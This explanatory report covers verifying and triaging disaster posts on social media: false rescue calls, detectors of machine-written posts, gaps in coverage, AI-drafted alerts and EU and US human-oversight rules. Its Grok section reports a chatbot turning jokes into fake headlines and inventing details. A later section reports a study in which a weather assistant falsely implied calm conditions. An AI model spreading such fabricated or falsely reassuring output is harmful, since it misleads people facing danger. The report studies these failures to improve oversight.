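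The person who alerted the city meant well, and many others were also passing on calls for help. The Asia Business Daily's *Artificial Earthquake Caused by the US* reports that people in the disaster area could not get through to fire stations, so users elsewhere shared their posts and contacted the stations for them. But a call for help looks more reliable when someone passes it on, because the city hears from a concerned member of the public instead of an unknown account. The journalist Julian Ryall reports that well-meaning users made false calls seem legitimate in this way. A volunteer team can reduce this risk by attaching the original post to every report and stating whether anyone has spoken to the person who wrote it.

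Duplicate posts cause a similar problem. The *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*, from the country's communications ministry (MIC), cites researchers who found many duplicate rescue requests and believed people had posted them to gain views. The researchers estimated that about 90% of the users posting duplicates were not Japanese speakers. A system that ranks reports by how many people repeat them, as CrisisTracker could, would move these requests up the list.

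The best estimate of how common false calls were comes from D-SUMM, a Japanese research system that summarised disaster reports on X for each municipality. In the first 24 hours after the Noto earthquake, it found 1,091 reports asking for rescue. Its developers estimated that 104, or just under 10%, were false. For the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, they counted 573 such reports and judged one to be false. MIC warns that these estimates may be wrong because they rely on checks such as whether an address exists. A false call with a real address, like the one in Wajima, could pass that check.

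D-SUMM also flagged reports that other posts contradicted, including 254 of the Noto rescue calls. If responders had ignored all 254, they would have missed at least 150 calls that the developers did not judge to be false. Contradiction is therefore a reason to check a call rather than reject it.

A reviewer might have caught the Wajima call by checking the account's earlier posts for signs of where the owner lived, or by reaching a neighbour. Neither a map nor the number of posts would have exposed it, since a desperate person might also post a dozen times in one evening. If the reviewer could not reach anyone nearby, sending the officers was still reasonable, because most calls were probably genuine. The trip did the most harm if another family was waiting for the same officers.

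### Rumours, old footage and invented warnings

Most false posts don't ask for rescue. X told the Japanese government that the main false posts on its platform about the Noto earthquake included roughly 21,000 related to rescue requests and about 100,000 that mentioned an "artificial earthquake". People repeated the same claim after a powerful earthquake in Kumamoto in the summer of 2026. One post received more than two million views in two days, according to Jiji Press' *Expert Warns of Disinformation over Kumamoto Earthquake* (2026).

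A false claim about the cause of an earthquake adds to what the software has to filter out, though it doesn't send anyone to the wrong address. A system that tracks rumours can also count warnings about a rumour as posts spreading it, because both use the same words. After another Japanese earthquake, Jiji Press' *False Info Spreads on Social Media after Japan Quake* counted more than 6,000 posts with phrases such as "artificial earthquake". About 20% of them were warnings, so a simple count of mentions would overstate how many people were spreading the claim.

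Other rumours can deter people from seeking help. Bittle (2026) recounts in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation* that after the Maui wildfires of 2023, accounts alleged that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied for emergency aid. A reviewer can't remove such a post from the platform, but she can alert the agency to the rumour so that it can respond. Bittle argues that agencies now have fewer staff to do this, and that the major platforms have given up on fact-checking.

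People can now produce convincing false posts with little effort. In July 2026, *AI’s latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, 2026) described a mixture of AI-generated and recycled videos about disasters in Venezuela and China. In September, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a series of viral AI-generated videos that showed alarming weather alerts for individual US states. Such reports show that this material reaches many people, but they are a poor basis for estimating its share of disaster posts.

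A reviewer can check a supposed weather warning with the national weather service in about a minute. Recycled footage takes longer, because the reviewer has to find an earlier copy or compare the buildings with pictures of the area. A detector of AI-generated images would not help, since the video is real and only the stated date or place is wrong.

### Can software detect machine-written posts?

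If software could tell which posts a machine had written, a system could set them aside before they reached a reviewer. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, tested whether existing detectors can do this. They took 3,000 real posts about nine disasters from 2012 to 2017 and prepared four versions of each:

- the original post
- the same post after an AI model had corrected its spelling and grammar
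- a new post that a model wrote from a list of the original's facts
- that new post with some fear, sadness, anger or hope added

The first two versions counted as human-written and the other two as machine-written. The machine-written posts can look entirely ordinary. One reads, "At least 319 people were killed by Mexico's earthquake, officials say".

Two of the methods they tested, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable. Binoculars calculates a ratio:

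B = how surprising the text is to model 1 / how surprising model 1 would find the words that model 2 predicts

The division adjusts for unusual subjects, which make any text harder to predict. A low B suggests that a machine wrote the text. A third method asks an LLM whether a person or a machine wrote the post. Zhou and Zhan tested 14 combinations of these methods with models from five families. AUC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517, so none did meaningfully better than guessing. One likely reason is that a post of about 15 words gives these methods very little to measure.

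The researchers also tested OSM-Det, a detector designed for social media, which had an AUC of 0.521. The table shows what share of each kind of post the detectors flagged as machine-written. For all rows but the second, they had set the threshold using posts from other disasters, aiming to flag no more than 5% of human-written posts.

| Detector | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged |
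|---|---|---|
| Highest recall among the 14 combinations | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| OSM-Det, original threshold | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| OSM-Det, new threshold | 10.4% | 6.7% |
| OSM-Det, partly retrained on disaster posts | 28.1% | 1.7% |

The detector in the first row flagged a larger share of human posts than of machine-written ones. Changing its threshold would not have solved the problem, because the two groups received very similar scores.

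Retraining the detector raised its AUC to 0.817, but much of the improvement came from clues the researchers had accidentally left in the data. When they removed user names that the model had invented, they left a stray retweet marker in 10.8% of the machine-written posts and in none of the human ones. A simple classifier using only seven surface features, such as this marker, hashtags and length, reached an AUC of 0.784 at telling original posts from the machine's factual ones. The retrained detector scored 0.733 on the same task. When the researchers removed the clues they had identified and trained the detector again, its score fell to 0.594.

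Even the retrained detector's 28.1% detection rate would be of little use in a real stream, where machine-written posts may be rare. If 200 of 10,000 posts were machine-written, the detector would flag about 56 of them, along with 167 posts by people. If the system discarded every flagged post, three-quarters of the discarded posts would be by people, possibly including calls for help.

The test used a single small model to write the fakes, and the detectors also used fairly small models. The newest detectors might do better, but the newest models might also write posts that are harder to detect. In 7% of the sets, the machine's factual post was identical to the corrected human one, so no detector could tell them apart, but that is too few sets to explain scores near 0.5.

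Whether a person or a machine wrote a post is weak evidence of whether it is true. The machine-written posts in this dataset were meant to state only facts from real posts. A family might use an LLM to translate a genuine call for help, and a person can type a false one, as probably happened in Wajima. Zhou and Zhan therefore recommend checking the claim instead of the writing style, using evidence such as the account's history, the location, the timing and any images. Reviewers can look these up, but the study did not test how well they do so.

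### Calls that never reach a reviewer

People can miss out on help even when every post is honest. When Hurricane Harvey flooded the Houston area in August 2017, many residents could not get through to the emergency number 911 and asked for help on social media. Mihunov, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Twitter in disaster rescue*, surveyed people about this in January 2019, using a survey company's panel of Twitter users. Their screening questions give a rough idea of how many calls a system could have seen:

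| People affected by Harvey who took the survey | Number |
|---|---|
| Needed emergency rescue | 402 |
| Asked for rescue on Twitter | 195 |
| Used a hashtag when they asked | 48 |

Everyone in the table used Twitter, but only about half of those who needed rescue asked for it there. A system that collected posts by hashtag could have found at most 48 of the 402 people (12%), and only if its operator had thought of all 21 hashtags they used. The most popular hashtag, #HurricaneHarvey, also brought in news and general comment.

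A keyword search would have found more of the 195 but none of the 207 who used other means. Zhou and Zhan cite a classifier, VictimFinder, that identified Harvey rescue requests with an F1 score of 0.919, but that score applies only to posts that someone wrote and the system collected. *Social Media for Emergency Rescue* (2021) lists insufficient information among the flaws that affected about half of the requests, so finding a request was not always enough.

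Of the 195 people who asked for help on Twitter, 70% got a response there and 43% got help. Phoning relatives or friends brought help to 65% of those who tried it, and calling 911 brought help to 38%. These figures depend on what people remembered more than a year later. They also leave out anyone who died, and probably many who moved away.

A reviewer could have helped some of these people by replying. Mihunov and colleagues found that 29% of respondents did not know whether their tweets had reached first responders. A short answer such as "We have your address but no boat yet, keep trying 911" takes seconds to write and lets a family decide what to do next. If a post lacks an address, the reviewer can ask for one. To reach people who never post, responders still need phone lines, neighbours and door-to-door crews.

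### Districts that post less

If the people who post differ from those who need help, a map of posts can lead responders to send aid to the wrong districts even when every post is true. Suppose a flood leaves 1,000 households in each of two districts needing help, and 8% of them post about it in one district but only 1% in the other. The map will show 80 calls for help in the first district and 10 in the second, although the need is the same. A perfect classifier would still produce this map, and a reviewer who read all 90 posts would find no errors in them.

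The Harvey survey suggests that such differences can be large. The table compares the people who asked for rescue on Twitter with Houston residents in general.

| | Asked for rescue on Twitter | Houston residents |
|---|---|---|
| Household income above $50,000 | 70% | 50% |
| Own their home | 81% | 43% |
| White Hispanic | 17% | 45% |
| Do not speak English | 3% | 10% |
| Born in the United States | 91% | 70% |

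The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The respondents came from a flooded region much larger than the city, including suburbs where more people own their homes, and people who join a survey company's panel may be unusual in other ways. Black people made up 27% of respondents and 22% of Houston residents, so the survey gives no evidence that they were less likely to ask for rescue on Twitter. Research cited in *Beyond What Is Visible* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did find that Black and Hispanic people were under-represented in tweets about disasters, to a degree that varied by region. Older people, rural areas and poorer communities also tend to be less visible.

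There is less evidence on language, but an operator can exclude people just by choosing certain search terms. To study the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, Ma and colleagues searched for "wildfire", "bushfire", "California fire" and two abbreviations. A Spanish post that mentioned only an "incendio" would not have matched. Adding translated search terms is an easy improvement, and a reviewer who speaks the language could suggest the words people actually use.

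A disaster can also stop people from posting in the places it hits hardest. MIC reports that power cuts and broken transmission lines put mobile base stations on the Noto Peninsula out of action for long periods. Few posts from a village might mean either that little has happened there or that nobody can get a signal.

Ma and colleagues tried to compensate for uneven posting with a model that estimates the mood of each city. Where a city has few posts, the model also learns from posts in cities with similar incomes, housing and hazards. It also uses data on people's visits to shops and other places. It had the highest F1 of the models they compared, at 0.59 for the California fires and 0.76 for Hurricane Helene, and the borrowed posts helped most where local ones were scarce. This may give a better picture of public feeling, but an estimate based on posts from a similar city can't show that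 a particular street has flooded. *EQUAL*, a summarisation system still in development, searches more widely for information about groups such as older people and non-English speakers. It can find neglected posts, but it still depends on someone having posted the information.

Official figures have gaps too. Rice University's *Social media provide critical information missed by FEMA* (2018) reports that FEMA's estimates missed almost half of the Hurricane Harvey damage reports people made on social media. The two sources are more useful together, because each can point to places the other has missed.

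A person can notice a hidden district only by looking at the whole map, but the usual review screen shows one post at a time. With the map, an analyst could compare the number of calls from each district with its population, the depth of the water and how much people there normally post. If a deeply flooded district has almost no calls, she should phone someone there or send a crew.

### Losing access to the posts

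Most of the systems and benchmarks described so far depended on Twitter, which used to give researchers broad access to old and new tweets. Since 2023 the company has made access far more restricted and expensive. *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (Delos Reyes, Douglas and Kitamoto, 2026) describes this change as a growing obstacle to research. Some teams, including Ma and colleagues, now buy access through a commercial service, but a volunteer group may not be able to afford that in a disaster.

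A system that receives only some of the posts is more likely to miss information that few people post. D-SUMM analysed 10% of Japanese posts on X. In a random 10% sample, a call for help posted only once has a 10% chance of being included, while a rumour that appears in 40 separate posts has a 98.5% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). Such a sample may be good enough for spotting large events or comparing districts, but it is a poor way to find one person who needs help.

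Restricted access also makes it harder to test systems on new disasters. Delos Reyes and colleagues suggest using synthetic tweets instead. They give a small LLM a place and a level of damage taken from a real earthquake tweet, and the model writes a new tweet to match. A program then checks three things:

- whether the tweet contains the name of the place
- whether its wording resembles real tweets reporting that level of damage
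- whether it differs enough from the tweets already accepted

If a synthetic tweet fails a check, the model that wrote it gets an explanation and tries again. The method is cheap and lets researchers create examples for places with few labelled tweets. But the first check rejects every tweet that doesn't name its location, so the test would contain no posts like "water rising on our street". A system could do well on the test and still fail on these posts, which give operators the most trouble. Synthetic tweets also can't show who will stay silent in the next disaster or what new rumours will spread.

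### A news summary that nobody checked

The errors described so far affect responders first, but an automatic summary can show a false claim directly to the public. In early April 2024, X began testing news summaries written by its AI chatbot, Grok. According to Quartz, these replaced the list of trending topics for paying users. Grok turned the latest posts on a subject into a headline and an explanatory paragraph, with a notice that it could make mistakes.

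After an earthquake shook New York, X users joked that the mayor would send thousands of police officers into the subway to shoot the earthquake before it happened again. The chatbot Grok presented the joke as news, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024). The OECD's public register of AI incidents also lists the case, as *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation by Mistaking Jokes for Real News* (2024).

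Probably few people believed that police would shoot an earthquake, and the reports don't identify anyone who acted on the summary. A headline from the same month was more dangerous because it was plausible. On 4 April X promoted the story "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", according to Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024). There had been no such attack. The Decoder attributes the headline to users' speculation about a possible attack. Someone in Tel Aviv who saw it might have run for a shelter, or called relatives and added to the load on the phone network.

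In both cases people posted jokes or guesses, and the software removed the signs that they were not reports. Grok could also invent details. When basketball fans wrote that a player was "throwing bricks", meaning that he kept missing, it produced a story about him vandalising houses, complete with broken windows and an investigation by the authorities. An invented detail in a flood summary, such as an open shelter or a closed bridge, could send people into danger.

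An editor would have stopped the earthquake story at a glance. The missile story would have taken a little longer to check, but she could have opened the posts, seen that they were only speculation and looked for a report from a news agency or the Israeli authorities. If a platform published ten emergency summaries an hour and each took five minutes to check, one person could approve them all, whereas keeping up with individual posts in the invented flood described earlier took 26 reviewers. Checking would delay each summary by a few minutes, and an editor may accept a fluent draft too readily because of automation bias.

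The notice that Grok could make mistakes was a weak substitute, because it left readers to check the summaries. People caught in extreme weather are among the least able to do that. Amber Silver, who studies disaster communication at the University at Albany, told Bittle that they urgently need facts but have almost no way to get reliable information.

In August 2024, X changed its Grok chatbot after election officials from five US states complained that it had given false information about ballot deadlines (Fernando, 2024). This shows that X can act when officials identify a specific error, but the change concerned elections, so it is not evidence that anyone now checks summaries of emergencies. The change also came weeks after the false answers, and a correction that slow would be useless to someone deciding whether to leave home during a flood.

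## What do emergency managers and the rules require of a human check?

Before acting on a post, emergency managers generally want a person to confirm it. From December 2027, EU law will require human oversight of some systems that rank emergencies. But managers rarely specify how many errors the checker should catch, and the law sets no number. Many agencies have no staff to spare for checking.

### What managers need before they act

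In *Engage and Mobilize!*, Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025) analysed 153 survey responses from people who worked in emergency management, collected between March and September 2022. The United States accounted for 47% of the responses, Portugal for 36% and other European countries for the rest. They also interviewed 11 of the respondents.

Five of the 11 said location was a problem. One county planner described asking people who had left out their location where they were, but said that some don't want to tell the government. Several also found it hard to tell whether a post was accurate and current, or, as one put it, "what's useful and what's people exaggerating things". Pictures and videos helped because they can show how deep the water is and whether it has entered houses.

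Almost none of the first responders interviewed for *Situational Awareness Enhanced through Social Media Analytics* (2019) acted on social media alone. Several sent staff to look at the affected area and help if necessary. Others verified posts about power cuts and passed them to the electricity company.

By these standards, the post about the grandmother upstairs is a lead to follow up. A reviewer could ask for the address, and a team already nearby could check it. Waiting for a second post to confirm the first would be a mistake, because there may never be one.

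More than three-quarters of respondents to the 2022 survey said their agencies used social media daily or weekly. Much of this use was for talking to the public, though, and fewer than 20% named continuous monitoring as a purpose. When asked for the most critical barrier to using social media in an emergency operations centre, 36% chose a lack of staff or management support and 29% chose unverified information. The survey recruited volunteers through professional networks, so it probably overstates how much agencies use social media.

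These two barriers are connected, because verifying posts takes staff. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) cites research that found more than half of local US agencies have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. Greenberg and Anderson consulted 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. In the first workshops, officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns most often named situational awareness, or knowing what is happening, as their greatest challenge. One county official said they were "still hand jamming that information", meaning entering it manually.

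The people Greenberg and Anderson consulted wanted AI to help with this, but they wanted a person to validate its output before anyone acted on it. One jurisdiction has an experienced planner check an LLM's assessments of its emergency plans. A one-person office can't do the same during a flood, because the person who would check the output is also answering the phone, opening shelters and briefing the mayor.

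### Who answers a call for help posted online?

Purohit and colleagues cite a 2010 survey for the American Red Cross in which 80% of the general population expected national emergency agencies to monitor social media regularly so that they could respond promptly. An interviewee from an international emergency response centre recalled receiving 20,000 comments during wildfires in Turkey, some asking for help and others giving thanks for it. Someone had to read them to find out which requests came from people in danger, since many may have been appeals for aid to the country.

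Responsibility is clearer once an agency acts. One of Greenberg and Anderson's guiding principles is that public officials remain accountable for decisions based on AI output. This covers a duty officer who sends a boat to the wrong street. It's less clear who is accountable when a classifier rejects a call for help and nobody sees it, because the officer made no decision about that post. If a digital volunteer does find such a post, they usually have no authority to send anyone.

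Before a disaster, an agency can state on its accounts whether anyone reads replies, at what hours, and which number to call in an emergency. It can also agree with volunteer groups on who will receive urgent posts and confirm receipt. If a one-person office can't monitor posts at night, saying so is safer than leaving a family to wait for an answer. That notice doesn't help people who can't get through by phone, so a larger agency might monitor posts for several small ones during a major flood.

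### Signing off a public alert

Sign-off is the last chance to catch a mistake before output reaches the public. In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the US Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a graphic of where the storm might bring a "sting jet" of high winds. According to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), the manager had made the graphic with a chatbot and it was inaccurate. A meteorologist noticed the problem and called Laura Myers, who directs a public-safety centre at the University of Alabama.

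The manager approved this graphic by choosing to publish it, but had also asked for it and apparently didn't know enough meteorology to see what was wrong. A useful sign-off would have come from someone who could recognise the error, such as a forecaster. According to Bittle, most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, yet experts believe its use is already widespread. A ban that staff ignore makes sign-off harder, because a supervisor may not know a draft came from a chatbot.

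Alerts written by people are often incomplete too. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) examined 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to mobile phones between 2012 and 2022. Only 8.5% included all five things the study checked for: who sent the alert, what the hazard was, where it was, when it would strike and what people should do. Officials most often left out the source and the time.

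The United States requires little of the people who send alerts. Sutton (2025) told Congress in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* that before a local authority can use the federal alert system, one person must take a two-hour online course and one must show that they can send a message. Nobody has to show that they can write a clear one. An official can pass the monthly proficiency test by sending the words "Test, Test, Test". Hawes (2025) reports in *Local Officials Have a Powerful Tool to Warn Residents of Emergencies* that some alerts also come too late or not at all.

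This is the best argument for machine drafting. Snair, Miller and Erwin make it in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, using a sample alert full of abbreviations, such as "initiate SIP protocols" for "shelter in place". Snair runs an AI company, so he has a stake in the argument, and the sample comes from an exercise set in an invented county. But the study of real alerts supports their complaint.

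It doesn't follow that an agency needs an LLM. Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, tested alerts written with a standard list of contents and a set procedure. People understood and believed these better than alerts written in the current style, even when the latter were complete. Ordinary software could lead an official through the same steps. Take this invented alert for the flood:

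"Eastfield Emergency Management: The river will flood homes east of Mill Road by 6 pm today. Leave now and go to Hill School."

A program can check that all five elements are present, but not whether Hill School is open or whether water already covers the road to it. The person signing off should therefore use the available minutes to check those facts rather than the wording. One city in Greenberg and Anderson's workshops is building dispatch software that automatically prepares notifications for a person to approve.

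Human sign-off becomes impractical when a chatbot answers each resident separately. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) used real US weather alerts to test a weather assistant based on Anthropic's Claude. He counted how often it implied that conditions were calm while a warning was in force.

| What the model received | False reassurance |
|---|---|
| Official alerts and the assistant's full instructions | 0 of 66 answers |
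| Official alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 |
| No alerts and neutral instructions | 26 of 69 |
| No alerts, with an instruction to disclose that it could not see them | 31 of 69 |

Access to the alerts solved this problem, while telling the model to admit its blind spot didn't help. But with neutral instructions, the model raised some alarm in 87.5% of the 32 cases with no alert. Fadurudeen also found that a system could treat the weather service's test messages as real warnings.

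The model never denied outright that a warning existed. It only implied that things were calm, which is hard for a simple program to detect. An automatic check based on word patterns missed 53 of the 57 cases that Fadurudeen found by reading the answers. Only one person labelled the answers, so another reader might have counted differently. Still, the test suggests that people could usefully check a system of this kind before launch, by reading a few hundred answers and blocking the release if they find too many errors, although they couldn't approve every answer during a storm.

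### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits and monitor how it works. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the other abilities they must have:

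- remain aware that they may rely too much on the output (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

In a flood, a reviewer would need to know, for example, that the classifier often misses posts without place names. She would also need a button to move a post from "irrelevant" to "urgent", and someone would need the power to switch off automatic rejection. Labelling alone would not meet these requirements.

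The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes that Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A volunteer who can correct a label but can't reach the control room may lack the most important kind of authority.

Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. A separate article requires the system to be suitably accurate, but a system and its reviewers can each look adequate and still miss the same posts. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since warnings about AI error had mixed results in the experiments described earlier.

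### Does the Act cover systems that sort posts?

The AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out the entry on emergencies, point 5(d). This entry covers systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritise their dispatch, and systems that triage emergency patients.

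A social-media post may not count as an "emergency call", especially if the writer addressed it to friends. But the part of the rule about dispatch doesn't depend on how the request arrived. Duties depend on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, so two agencies using similar classifiers could have different duties. The table gives a probable reading for four invented systems.

| Intended purpose | Probably high-risk? |
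|---|---|
| Rank posts so that a control room sends boats in that order | Yes, because it sets priorities for dispatch |
| Sort messages that residents send to an official emergency account | Yes, if these count as emergency calls |
| Map damage by district for recovery planners | No, because it neither handles calls nor guides dispatch |
| Remove duplicates before people read every remaining post | Perhaps not, because it only prepares the material |

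The last row depends on an exemption for systems that do only preparatory work and pose no significant risk. The Commission's example is a program that compiles attendance records for managers without scoring or flagging anyone. A classifier that flags urgent posts does much more, so its provider would have trouble claiming the exemption. Even removing duplicates could affect a rescue if the program wrongly merged two calls.

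Adding a reviewer in name only would not keep a system out of the high-risk class either. The Commission gives another example, in which a ride-hailing company uses an algorithm to set drivers' pay. It classes the system as high-risk because human oversight "exists formally", but in practice the algorithm determines pay and appeals rarely change the result. The example concerns employment, but a control room that nearly always follows a machine's ranking would be in a similar position.

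Other search tools may fall outside the list. According to *GeoAI and the Law Newsletter*, the draft guidelines classify search-and-rescue systems that look for people in drone or satellite pictures of vast uninhabited areas as not high-risk. The drafts, published in May 2026, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026).

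None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved the start date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high-risk AI systems*. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a legal newsletter. The later date matters mainly for systems already in use before the duties begin. It's also uncertain how the duties would apply to volunteers who build a map overnight, since the Act's definition of a user excludes personal, non-professional activity.

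### US federal and humanitarian rules

In April 2025, the White House budget office told US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, keep monitoring them, train their operators and provide human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some circumstances.

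A system used to direct FEMA rescue teams would probably qualify, while one used to gather background for a briefing might not. The memorandum doesn't bind the state and local agencies that respond first to most emergencies, so a county could use the same software without meeting the federal requirements, though state rules might still apply.

Humanitarian guidance has focused more on data than on reviewers' accuracy. The UN humanitarian coordination office's 2021 Data Responsibility Guidelines cover the safe, ethical and effective management of data in a response. They give an aid agency reasons to restrict who can see a caller's phone number and to delete it once it is no longer needed, but they set no limit on how many calls for help the agency's reviewers may miss.

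### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also found that the policies give false assurance that a person will catch the errors, which makes it acceptable for governments to use flawed tools they might otherwise have rejected.

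Rules that require human review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. Suppose a vendor sells a county a classifier that misses many calls for help, and the county assigns one volunteer to review 1,020 posts an hour. A family drowns after the volunteer overlooks their post. The county can point out that its procedure required human review, as did the vendor's manual. The blame can then fall on the volunteer, who didn't choose the classifier or the workload and couldn't have read all the posts.

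Green's first point is too broad for some disaster work. After Hurricane Dorian, volunteers rejected thousands of mislabelled pictures, many of them obvious mistakes such as maps. A manager can also send someone to look at a street, whereas nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will commit another crime. But Green's point holds for posts that the system rejects with high confidence, because reviewers seldom see them, and for errors that take local knowledge the reviewer lacks.

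Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight, rather than letting algorithms decide alone. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also recommends this. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the case before the agency adopted the tool. An agency would have to do this before a disaster, because there is no time during one.

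### Requiring evidence that the check works

The best reply to Green is to accept much of his argument and call for better rules. A rule could require an agency to test the system and its reviewers together, under the workload they would face in a disaster. The agency could replay posts from a past flood at their original speed and count how many known calls for help reached someone able to respond, and how long each took. If 80 of 100 calls got through, the true rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. The agency could then compare the result with what it would find without the system and decide whether it was good enough.

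Rules for human review have to account for the time it takes. In the invented flood described earlier, even ten reviewers could not keep up with the posts the system sent them, so a procedure that requires review of every flagged post would be impossible to follow. The agency should set a maximum load for each reviewer and decide in advance how to handle the overflow, for example by passing it to a partner agency.

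Reviewers also need authority to act on what they find. A volunteer should be able to send an urgent post straight to a named duty officer, and the officer should be able to pause a public summary without asking the vendor. Both need to know they won't be punished for a reasonable false alarm. Otherwise they have a reason to accept the system's output, since that is easier to defend afterwards.

Responsibility for an error could then fall on whoever controlled its cause. The vendor would answer for error rates it concealed, and the agency for its choice of tool, thresholds and number of reviewers. A reviewer would answer only for posts that she had the time, information and authority to handle. This would work only if the system recorded which posts each person saw, the machine's suggestion for each post and the person's decision.

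Small agencies could not easily run such tests themselves. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergency managers are choosing among many AI products with limited time, technical capacity and standardised information about how well they perform. A state or national body could test each product once, with reviewers of different skill levels, and publish the results. Each county would still need a short local exercise, because a test with ten trained reviewers does little to show how an office with one employee would perform.

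A strict requirement could also leave that employee without a tool, and searching by hand could miss more posts than the untested system would have. A rule could allow for this by requiring less evidence where the software only adds posts to those that staff already read, and much more where it filters out posts that nobody will then read.
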